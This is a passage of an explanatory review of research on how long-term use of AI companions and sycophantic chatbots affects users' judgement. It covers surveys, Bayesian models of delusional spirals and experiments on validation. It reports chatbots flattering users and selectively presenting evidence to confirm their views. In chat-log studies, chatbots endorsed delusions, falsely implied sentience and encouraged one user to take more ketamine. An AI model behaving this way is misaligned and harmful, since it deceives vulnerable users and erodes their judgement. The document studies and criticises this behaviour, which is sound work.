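# How long-term use of AI companions affects moral and epistemic judgement

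## What is an AI companion, and what counts as a change in judgement?

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose, but many people also use a general assistant such as ChatGPT this way, returning for months to talk about their day, their worries and the people around them. Most of the longer studies measure whether users end up lonelier or happier. Whether the relationship changes their judgement is a separate question. Someone who talks to an agreeable chatbot for a year may get better or worse at telling what is true, judging their own conduct and taking responsibility for it.

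### Companion apps, assistants and agents

People confided in even the first chatbot, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966. It mostly rephrased what users typed, as a psychotherapist might, yet people felt that it understood them and asked for time alone with it, as Smith, Bradbury and Karney recount in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025).

Replika, an app released in 2017, is the best-known modern AI companion. Its website promises a companion that is "Always on your side", which is more natural to want from a friend than from an adviser. In one survey that Smith and colleagues cite, 88% of 145 Replika users called the chatbot their partner, though people who answer such surveys are probably among the keenest users. Character.AI offers role-play with many invented characters. According to a Chinese trade report, 杨's *Character.AI破产启示录* (2026), it has more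 than 20 million monthly users, who spend about 75 minutes a day on it, but only about 139,000 paying subscribers. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and according to its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it will wind the platform down if no buyer comes forward to run it.

General assistants reach far more people. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT app passed one billion monthly users in June 2026, by the market research firm Sensor Tower's count. Only some of those people use it as a companion, and how many depends heavily on the definition. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts "AI companion users" at 27% of American adults online. That figure is too high, because it includes anyone who had used a language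 model in the past six months just to amuse themselves.

Rainie and Husser (2026) published the full tables under the same title, and these allow a stricter count. Of the 27%, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. When asked to describe the relationship, 45% chose "just a tool" and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. So perhaps one American adult in twenty (17% of 27%) has a companion in the ordinary sense. This estimate depends on the wording, since 31% of the same group said yes when later asked directly whether they considered AI a friend.

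ChatGPT was the most-used chatbot for 54% of the group, and Character.AI for 1%. Experiments on general chatbots are therefore closer to companion use than they may look. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a summary of a Stanford workshop report, quotes the report's position that companionship is "a mode of use, not only a product category". That seems right for our purposes, but someone who tries a chatbot for an experiment has not adopted it as a confidant, whatever the product.

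A newer type is the personal agent, a language model with software that lets it keep lasting memories, wake up on a schedule and write to the user first. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source projects and interviewed ten people who had built or modified such companions. The companion projects more often stored the model's own inferences about the user and the relationship, while assistant projects used the same kind of memory to track tasks. If a user complains about a friend in March, the model could store a one-sided view of that friend that still affects its replies in June. Feng and colleagues did not run the software, and interviews with ten enthusiasts cannot establish how common any of this is. But their findings do make one of the limits that Smith and colleagues described a year earlier out of date. Users then complained of having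 to remind their companions of their own names.

All these products run on language models, which tend to agree with users because of how developers train them. A model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. Developers then have people compare or rate its answers, and train it further to give more answers like the ones those people preferred. As Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements*, these methods take account of what people prefer at the moment, but not of how their preferences fare over time. People often like to hear that they are right, so training partly rewards agreement. The result is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or affirm the user whether or not this is warranted. Social sycophancy affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image rather than a factual claim. Ratings are only one cause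 of sycophancy, and models do disagree with people, but 35% of the Elon group said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

### A missed event

Suppose Tom promised to come to the opening of a friend's first exhibition. He had a bad week, fell asleep on the sofa and missed it, then wrote to her the next afternoon. She replied with two words. That evening he tells his AI companion the story and asks who was in the wrong.

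This is a common request. In the Elon survey, 53% of the companion group agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. Asking for such advice also involves two capacities at once.

Epistemic judgement is the capacity to form beliefs that follow the evidence and to be only as confident in them as the evidence warrants. Tom knows that he promised to go and did not. He does not know whether her short reply means that she is furious, hurt or busy taking down chairs. If he judges well, he will think it likely that she minded and stay unsure about the rest. The companion then tells him that she is being unfair. It has only Tom's account, so its agreement adds almost no evidence about her. If Tom comes away more certain that she is overreacting, he is more confident than his evidence warrants.

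Moral judgement is the capacity to see what one owes others, including when one is at fault, and to act on it. Here that probably means apologising without mentioning the bad week, and offering to see the show another day. By this definition, someone who can explain precisely why he should apologise but never does has defective moral judgement.

A person can have one without the other. Tom may understand exactly how his friend feels and do nothing, or he may be eager to make amends because he wrongly thinks his friend is angry.

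Affective comfort is feeling better, understood or supported after an exchange, and it is distinct from both capacities. In the Elon group, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, while only 17% said they often or sometimes feel judged. Tom may well sleep better after the conversation, which is a real benefit, but his relief doesn't show whether he answered his own question correctly. Comfort also differs from moral formation, which is the gradual development, through practice and correction, of the dispositions that lead a person to judge and act well.

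### Verdict, habit and capacity

The claim that AI changes people's judgement can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for the mildest as if it supported the most alarming.

One kind of change is a different verdict on a single case. Tom thought he was mostly to blame, but after ten minutes with the companion he thinks she was. Researchers can measure this in one sitting by asking people for their verdict before and after the conversation.

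Another is a changed habit of judging. After some months, whenever Tom quarrels with someone, he first collects the points in his own favour, or opens the app before he has thought about the matter. Opening the app first is a form of belief offloading, which means relying on an outside source, here an AI, to form, keep or revise one's beliefs. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, a national poll by Rainie and Anderson (2026), 39% of language-model users reported something similar, saying they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. These are self-reports, and the poll did not test respondents.

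The most serious change is in capacity, where Tom can no longer judge such cases well even when he tries. To show this, a researcher would have to take the companion away, give him fresh cases and a good reason to get them right, and find that he does worse than he would have done without the months of use. Satellite navigation is a rough parallel. A driver may follow the device on one trip, switch it on for every trip, or be unable to find the way without it. Mitchell and colleagues cite work that links navigation aids to a decline in specific skills, so the worry has some basis. But the ability to judge a quarrel may not decline in the same way, because people who use a companion still get practice at it in daily life.

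Any of these changes can also be for the better. Suppose the friend had told Tom not to bother coming, and he was tormenting himself anyway. A companion that led him to blame himself less would have improved his judgement. To call a shift towards "I was right" damage, researchers need a standard for the right answer. Factual questions usually have one, but for moral questions researchers have to use substitutes, such as the view of people with no stake in the quarrel, or the user's willingness to apologise and repair things. These substitutes are reasonable but imperfect, because uninvolved people can be wrong and a user may not owe an apology.

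### Compared with what?

A change in Tom's judgement between before and after is, by itself, weak evidence of the companion's effect. The same conversation can look harmful, harmless or helpful depending on what he would otherwise have done that evening, and studies test different alternatives.

- No AI. Tom might have drifted round to his own side by morning without any help, or round to hers. A group that gets no chatbot shows how far people move on their own.

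- A neutral AI, meaning an experimental chatbot that sets out several views and neither affirms nor challenges the user. This separates the effect of agreement from everything else that comes with a chat, such as putting the story into words and getting an attentive reply.

- A challenging AI, meaning an experimental chatbot that questions the user's view and offers counterarguments. This can show whether opposition helps. It is a poor baseline if used alone, because a gap between users of an agreeable bot and users of a challenging one could come from either bot.

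- A human friend. Friends take sides as well, and often hear only one version. For someone deciding where to bring a quarrel this is the most useful comparison, and it is the hardest to run, since no researcher can hand out old friends at random.

Smith and colleagues give some reason to expect the friend to differ. Drawing on decades of research on human relationships, they argue that chatbots make only superficial requests of their users. A companion has no exhibition for Tom to miss, so he gets no practice with it in negotiating or giving something up for someone else. This argument is theoretical, and how much the lack of practice matters to someone who also has human friends is an empirical question.

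People who choose to use AI companions may already differ from those who don't, so a comparison group alone can't show that the companion changed their judgement. In the Elon tables, 29% of the least sociable respondents had used AI when lonely, against 15% of the most sociable. If a survey found that heavy users judge their quarrels worse, the companion might be the cause, or people with few friends and many quarrels might both judge worse and use companions more. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide who gets the agreeable chatbot and who gets the neutral one, so that the groups start out alike on average, even in ways the researcher didn't measure. A later difference beyond what chance would produce can then be attributed to the chatbot. That conclusion is less secure if people drop out unevenly, for example because a challenging chatbot annoyed them.

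Studies usually report the size of such a difference as an effect size, *d*, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average). For example, people might rate their willingness to apologise from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the neutral group averages 5.0 and the agreeable group 4.7, then *d* = 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which is small by convention. If the agreeable group averaged 3.8 instead, *d* would be 0.8, which is large.

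If we pick one person at random from each group, and scores are bell-shaped, the person from the neutral group will be the more willing to apologise about 56% of the time when *d* is 0.2 and about 71% of the time when it is 0.8. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Even when the effect is large, many people go against the trend, and a small effect may still matter if it recurs in every quarrel or affects millions of users.

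Null results need the same care. A trial with 100 people in each group that finds no difference at all still has a margin of error of roughly 0.28 in *d* either way, so it rules out a large effect but not a small one. A simple two-group trial needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2.

### How long is "long-term"?

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, quote a definition under which a companion must be able to "maintain long-term relationships with users". In a longitudinal study, they asked 110 companion users to chat with a generic bot once a week for four weeks, and about three quarters finished. From the third week on, participants began to see the bot more as they saw their own companions. This offers some hope that short studies can teach us about companions, but the finding concerns how people see a chatbot,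 not how well they judge things after using one.

Controlled studies typically last four weeks. Among those that Mitchell and colleagues list, one on repeated sycophantic conversations and one on a purpose-built companion each lasted three weeks, two others lasted four, and the longest lasted twelve. Many experiments on judgement consist of a single conversation. People use companions for much longer outside these studies. A survey of 92 companion users that Smith and colleagues cite found that the current relationship had lasted six months on average, and Feng and colleagues' interviewees reported between three months and two years of use. A Character.AI user who spent 75 minutes a day on the app would spend about 450 hours on it in a year.

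Studies could in principle run longer than four weeks, but people tire of scheduled chats and may behave differently when they know researchers will read the logs. Records of real use avoid both problems and can cover years. However, companies own most of these records, and without random assignment researchers cannot separate the chatbot's effects from those of other events in the user's life. Some researchers instead simulate long relationships, with a language model playing the user. This exposes nobody to harm, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that the simulated conversations become unrealistic as they get longer. Some studies do follow real people for a year, but they mostly measure loneliness and well-being. "Long-term" may therefore mean several days, a few weeks or a year of use, depending on the paper, and the year-long studies are the least likely to address Tom's question.

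## How can an agreeable chatbot lead a reasonable person away from the truth?

A person can reason correctly from a chatbot's replies and still end up wrong if those replies depend on what the person already believes. Two groups of researchers modelled this mathematically in 2026. The users in their models follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, and they don't ignore awkward evidence or hope for a particular answer. Their only mistake is to assume that the chatbot picks its evidence without regard to their opinions. Models like these can prove that such an outcome is possible, but finding out whether it happens requires studies of people.

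### Examples that fit the guess

Suppose someone is trying to work out a rule from examples. Let d₀ be the examples she has seen so far, and p(h | d₀) the probability she assigns to each possible rule h after seeing them. She tells a chatbot her current guess, h*, and the chatbot gives her a new example, d₁. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) compares two ways the chatbot might choose that example.

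An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and draws the example from the world. Over many rounds, the rule that best predicts the world pulls ahead of its rivals, so she ends up at the truth if the true rule is among those she is considering. An agreeable chatbot draws an example that would be typical if h* were true. She takes it for independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | g) p(g | d₀)

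The sum on the bottom runs over every rule g that she is considering, and gives the overall probability she assigned to seeing d₁.

Now imagine a large number of such users, who have all seen d₀ and who voice each guess as often as they find it probable. The agreeable chatbot will show them the example d₁ with frequency Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀), summed over all the guesses. This is the same sum as the one on the bottom of Bayes' rule. If we average the users' new beliefs, weighting each example by how often it turns up, the two sums cancel:

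average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = Σ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

The last step follows because the sum in the middle runs over all possible examples, and their probabilities under any one rule add up to 1. So the average belief in each rule, including the true one, does not change. The true rule plays no part in producing the examples, so the users learn nothing about it.

Individual users' beliefs do change, though. Suppose a hundred people each give the true rule a 70% chance and a false rule 30%. About 70 of them voice the true rule and become certain of it after seeing enough examples that fit it. The other 30 or so voice the false rule and become certain of that, even though they first thought the true rule was more likely. Average confidence in the true rule is still 70%.

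### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but an obvious guess is "even numbers going up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and got a new sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

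| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour, no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To break the guess but fit the true rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People given random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. About 70% of them still failed, but they had become much less sure of their guesses. By the definition of epistemic judgement used here, even those who failed did better than the default group, because their confidence fell when it should have.

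One of Batista and Griffiths' main predictions was that people who saw fitting examples would find the rule less often than people who saw guess-breaking ones. They did, but the gap was only 5.7 points and could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.143). The default chatbot also did worse than the guess-breaking one, but the difference only just passed the researchers' test (*p* = 0.043), and the large gap between default and random examples comes from an analysis they had not planned in advance. The results for confidence are much firmer, with a large gap between the fitting and guess-breaking groups (*d* = 1.04). More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating (16%, against 2% in the fitting group), but too few to explain a difference of more than 60 points.

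A fifth group talked to a chatbot that was instructed to praise them and make them feel clever, but was given no instructions about sequences. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than the default group, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than praise.

It is debatable whether the default chatbot was being sycophantic. If someone guesses "going up by two", 8-10-12 is an obvious next example, and Batista and Griffiths suggest that the model may have treated a request for help as a request for confirmation. The effect on the user is the same either way. A bigger limitation is that the game took most people under six minutes and nobody cared about the answer. Tom, who missed his friend's opening, cares a great deal about the answer to his question, and he can also phone her and ask.

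### A conversation that reinforces itself

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a longer conversation about a question with two possible answers. Suppose that Tom, after his friend's two-word reply, begins to fear, wrongly, that she wants to end the friendship. He starts out thinking this is 50% likely and talks it over with his companion. Each round of the model has four steps.

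1. Tom voices one of the two views. He is more likely to voice the one he finds more probable, so at 50% it is a coin toss, and at 80% he voices the fear four times in five.

2. The chatbot looks up two facts that bear on the question, such as details from messages Tom has pasted in. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards the false belief.

3. The chatbot picks a reply. If it is impartial, it reports one of the two facts at random. If it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the view Tom has just voiced, and makes something up if it has to. It is sycophantic in a fraction π of its replies and impartial in the rest.

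4. Tom updates his belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial. Then the next round begins.

A fact that supports the fear turns up with probability 3/5 if the fear is true and 2/5 if it is false. So each reply that validates the fear multiplies Tom's odds that it is true by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and each reply that points the other way divides them by 1.5. His confidence therefore depends only on the number of replies that validate the fear minus the number that point the other way.

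| Net replies supporting the fear | Odds | Tom's confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 9 | 38 to 1 | 97% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

No single reply is very persuasive, but twelve of them could fit into one evening. The process is dangerous because the fourth step leads back to the first. At 77% confidence, Tom voices his fear about three times in four, so a sycophantic chatbot supports it equally often, and his confidence rises again. This is a delusional spiral, a run of exchanges in which a user grows steadily more confident of something false. The example also shows that agreement need not be flattering, since Tom's companion is agreeing with his worst fear.

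Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic. In the other half, the user became sure of the truth for equally bad reasons, because the simulated chatbot only supported whatever the user had just said. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, users became sure of the falsehood significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot, although with 10,000 runs a very small difference can be statistically significant.

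They also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random. Its users sometimes spiralled too, but less often at every level. After a random falsehood misleads Tom, the next one is as likely to push him back as to mislead him further, whereas each sycophantic falsehood makes the next one more likely to push him the same way.

Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for the rate of sycophancy in real chatbots. As Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, the underlying study measured how often models changed their answers to mathematical and medical questions when challenged. That differs from supporting a user's worry about a friend, and the models tested are now several generations old. So the simulations are better evidence of how a spiral could work than of how many people it would affect.

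The model also leaves out most of Tom's life. In the model, his companion is his only source of evidence and never runs out of new facts, and he treats each one as fresh evidence. In reality, one phone call with a friend could outweigh a dozen of the companion's replies, so the model best fits someone who has stopped making such calls.

### Misleading someone with true statements

Chandra and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, which is to stop chatbots from making things up. They limited the sycophantic chatbot to the two true facts it had looked up, but it could still choose which one to report.

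Each fact favours the truth with probability 3/5, so both facts favour it in 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of rounds. In the other 64%, the chatbot has at least one true fact that supports the falsehood. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact in only 40% of rounds. So if Tom voices his fear, his companion can support it with a true fact nearly two-thirds of the time, even though most facts are against it.

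The truth still has an advantage, because if Tom voices the hopeful view instead, the chatbot can find a true fact to support it in 84% of rounds. Which way he drifts depends on how often he voices each view, which depends on what he already believes. With a chatbot that always panders, the chance that the next reply supports the fear is 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q), where q is his present confidence in it. This chance passes one half when q is about 71%, a tipping point above which Tom tends to drift away from the truth and below which he tends to drift back. If he gets just three more replies supporting the fear than supporting the hopeful view, his confidence in the fear rises from 50% to 77%, past the tipping point. If the chatbot panders in only half of its replies, the tipping point rises to about 92%, which he is much less likely to reach by bad luck.

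In the simulations, limiting the chatbot to facts reduced the number of spirals, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents a later model in which a user can settle into either of two stable interpretations, one of them delusional. When sycophantic feedback passes a critical level, it amplifies whatever leaning the user started with. If this is right, the same chatbot could be harmless to most people and harmful to those who are already half convinced of a delusion.

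### Does it help to know?

So far Tom has trusted his companion to be impartial. Chandra and colleagues next modelled a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but not how often his own chatbot picks them that way. As that user, Tom revises his beliefs about both his friend and the chatbot in each round.

Knowing that the chatbot may pander helps Tom a great deal. If it always agrees with him, he soon notices, stops treating its replies as evidence, and stays near 50%. He learns nothing about his friend, but the chatbot doesn't mislead him. A chatbot that panders only some of the time is harder to deal with, because its impartial replies are useful evidence and Tom can't tell which ones they are. If he dismisses every reply, he loses that evidence, and if he gives every reply some weight, an unlucky run of pandering will occasionally convince him. In simulations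 with a chatbot that made things up, informed users spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial one when between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the pandering became easy to spot. A chatbot limited to true facts was harder to detect, and it misled informed users more often than the one that made things up.

These risks are small, however. If a user starts at even odds and has an accurate picture of the chatbot, he will be right about 99% of the time when he is 99% sure. He can therefore be 99% sure and wrong in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy he considers possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that the increases are small in some cases, but reply that a tiny fraction of a billion users is still a great many people. That is a fair point about public health, but full knowledge would still protect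 almost everyone in the model.

Real people have much less than full knowledge of a chatbot's sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as justified. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the chat. In two groups, the banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot (*d* between −0.11 and −0.18) but did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right (*d* of −0.08 and −0.09) or how willing they were to repair things. A small benefit remains possible, since the margins of error extend to about −0.2. Everyone used the sycophantic chatbot for a single conversation of eight turns, so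 the experiment does not show whether people learn to discount what a companion says after knowing it for months.

Perhaps people who read a warning lower their opinion of the chatbot without going back to correct what they concluded from it. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the labels did not reduce how understood and cared for people felt. They suggest that sycophancy may work partly through those feelings, which the Bayesian models do not include.

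### Political opinions

According to the models, agreeable chatbots make people more certain, mainly by selecting evidence. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly about gun control with GPT-4o, which had instructions to validate their view, instructions to question it, or no instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

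Iyer found that the validating chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These are modest shifts from one short conversation, and nobody knows whether they would add up over a year of daily use. People who talked to the validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants tended to see the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased. This is close to the mistake users make in the Bayesian models, where they take a biased source for an impartial one.

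GPT-4o without instructions did not make people's views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would. In the number game, by contrast, the default chatbot was about as bad as one told to confirm people's guesses. The two studies used different models, and developers may well train chatbots to be more careful about gun control than about number puzzles. Neither result measures how chatbots behave in general, and neither study looked at how an ordinary chatbot discusses a user's friends.

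The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots offered facts for or against the participant's view, while others only agreed or disagreed. The agreeing chatbot left people with more extreme views than the disagreeing one did, but only when the chatbots offered facts. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the chat. These results fit both models well, because in them the harm comes from the choice of evidence and compliments have no effect.

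A later experiment suggests that tone matters a little too. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a study in which people used a chatbot to learn about ranked-choice voting, a topic on which many people have no firm view. The researchers separately varied whether the information favoured ranked-choice voting and whether the chatbot's tone was flattering. Biased information strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew something about the topic were less susceptible to both.

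These political questions have no agreed right answer, so the experiments cannot show that anyone moved away from the truth. But participants did become more certain after hearing one side, which is poor epistemic judgement whichever side is right. The experiments also lasted only minutes, and the three-week trial of repeated sycophantic conversations was about personal relationships rather than factual beliefs.

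### Logs of delusional spirals

Researchers studying what happens over months have had to rely on people who came forward after something went wrong. Chandra and colleagues describe the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. At some point he suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling into delusion.

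*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages, about 20,000 per person, from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of them were members of a support group. The researchers defined 28 codes for features such as a user endorsing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

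Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbot messages in these logs in one part of their paper, and in more than 80% in another. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance. About 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking, often about physics-defying inventions or about the chatbot having come to life. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, a general assistant, but all 19 users expressed friendship or love for the chatbot, so it had become their companion by the definition used here. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also tended to continue for much longer after either side expressed romantic interest.

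These patterns resemble the loop in Chandra's model, but frequent agreement in a log doesn't prove that agreement caused the beliefs. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) investigated this using logs from 19 users. They built a statistical model in which each delusional message from the user or the chatbot makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. A version in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the logs much better than one in which it only echoed the user.

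The strongest accumulated influence, though, ran from the chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones, and on average it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion. The chatbot's influence on the user raised the odds of a delusional user message by about half. Users affected the chatbot strongly but briefly. Mehta and colleagues conclude that people tend to start a delusion and that the chatbot keeps it going. Chandra's chatbot responds only to what the user has just said, so its own earlier messages don't affect it. If real chatbots are affected by theirs, starting a new conversation might help more than the Bayesian models suggest, at least where the chatbot keeps no memory between conversations. Some users in Moore's study worked against this by writing ritual messages to bring "their" chatbot back each time they opened a new chat.

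We can't estimate how common delusional spirals are from logs like these. Moore and colleagues looked for people who had suffered harm, and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The nineteen cases could be drawn from a thousand similar ones or a million, and nobody has counted the people who had equally long and affectionate conversations and were fine. The Human Line Project, the support group that supplied many of the logs, had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, but that is a minimum count from which we can't calculate a rate.

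The evidence about cause is also weak. There was no comparison group of ordinary heavy users, so we don't know whether their chatbots were any less sycophantic. One behaviour coded as sycophancy, summarising what the user has just said, is something chatbots do all the time. Long conversations might encourage romantic messages, or romantic messages might prolong conversations. In the statistical model of Mehta and colleagues, the chatbot's messages help to predict what the user writes next, but a third factor, such as a manic episode, could drive both. Some of these people might have developed delusions without any chatbot. Psychiatrists described patients with delusions about mysterious machines as early as 1919, and others have since had delusions involving radio and television. An experiment could settle the matter, but it would be unethical to try to make people delusional.

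The logs are also getting old, and both GPT-4o and GPT-5 have since had several successors. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, report that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more in SpiralBench, a test in which one language model plays a vulnerable user and another replies. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in their smaller set of GPT-5 chats. The logs do show that chatbots in wide use supported delusions over thousands of messages, often with claims that went well beyond what the user had said.

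### Believing that the companion is conscious

All 19 users in Moore's study treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. If a chatbot speaks of its soul because the user has been talking about souls, its statement provides about as little evidence as the sequence 8-10-12 does for someone who has just guessed "going up by two", because both came from the person's own hypothesis. A user might still naturally take such a statement as evidence.

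In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) distinguishes ten attitudes that might lead someone to call a chatbot conscious. Some people may be playing along, as they would with a character in a film. Others may treat the chatbot as conscious to be on the safe side, without judging that it is. Among those who sincerely believe it, some would change their minds if they saw good evidence against it, while others would explain the evidence away. The most extreme attitudes are delusions that damage a person's life. Surveys in which most people say that ChatGPT is conscious can't separate these attitudes.

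Peters sees little evidence that current chatbots are conscious, but argues that even an irrational belief that they are can be "epistemically innocent", a term from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. A belief qualifies if it significantly helps a person gain or keep knowledge and they have no access to a less irrational belief that would do the same. Peters gives the example of a lonely or bereaved user who believes that a companion truly understands them. This encourages them to keep telling the story of their life, which may help preserve their memories and their sense of who they are, and they might not be able to bear giving up the belief. A newcomer's belief that a chatbot is conscious may also qualify if they can't imagine how a mere machine could talk like that. The belief doesn't qualify if the user could easily accept that the chatbot isn't conscious, but finds the conversations more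 fun when they believe it is.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. People tell their life stories to diaries, and many users seem to enjoy a companion while thinking of it as fiction, so believing that it is conscious may often be unnecessary. Peters cites studies in which companion users reported better mood and less loneliness, but offers no direct evidence that believing in a chatbot's consciousness improves anyone's memory or reasoning. He also accepts that the costs of a delusion may vastly outweigh such benefits. His argument is more convincing about blame, which is its main subject. Replika's makers advertise a companion that "cares", but state on a help page on the same site that it is not sentient. Peters argues that the harder a company works to make its chatbot seem conscious, the less we can blame users for believing it is, and the more responsibility the company bears.

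## Does one conversation change how people judge their own conduct?

A single conversation with a chatbot can change whether people think they were in the wrong, at least when they fill in a questionnaire straight afterwards. It is less clear how much of the change comes from the chatbot agreeing with them. The main experiments compared an agreeable chatbot with one that told people they had behaved badly, so some of the difference may come from the criticism.

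Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report those experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in *Science*. They first measured how often chatbots take the user's side, then tested how this affects people's view of their own conduct. The experiments had 2,405 participants, up from 1,604 in their 2025 preprint of the same title.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

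Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models three collections of text and recorded how often the answers approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

One dataset contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. The models approved far more often than those people had, and the paper's best-known figure comes from this comparison.

Another dataset held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the top comment said the writer was at fault. On average, the models' responses cleared the writer of fault in 51% of these cases. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o's response described the writer's intention to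 clean up as "commendable".

The 51% figure comes from a test in which the models could reply only with a verdict, and choosing verdicts at random would also have cleared half of the writers. Reddit users had judged every writer in the set to be in the wrong, so the figure shows that models often disagree with those judgements, but it can't show by itself that they lean towards the person asking. When the models could answer freely, the rate was 56%.

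The last collection held 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models approved in 47% of the answers that took a clear stand. In Cheng and colleagues' preprint, the rates ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek. There were no human answers for comparison.

### Per cent or percentage points?

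According to the summary in *Science*, AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as a model being 49% more likely than a human to affirm the user. If so, the models would have approved in about 58% of their answers, since the human advisers approved in 39% of theirs.

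In fact they approved in about 87%. The preprint lists the rate for each model on the advice questions, and the rates run from 77% to 94%. The gap between 39% and 87% is 48 percentage points, and the models approved more than twice as often as people did. So "49% more" means percentage points. (*Science* gives 49 in the summary and 48 in the results, and the preprint gave 50 and 47, but these small differences don't affect the reading.)

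These rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, and about 70% of answers did neither. Cheng and colleagues left those out because human raters could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. The preprint's counts allow a comparison that keeps every answer in:

| Answers to the advice questions | Humans | 11 models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly approved | 12% | 25% |
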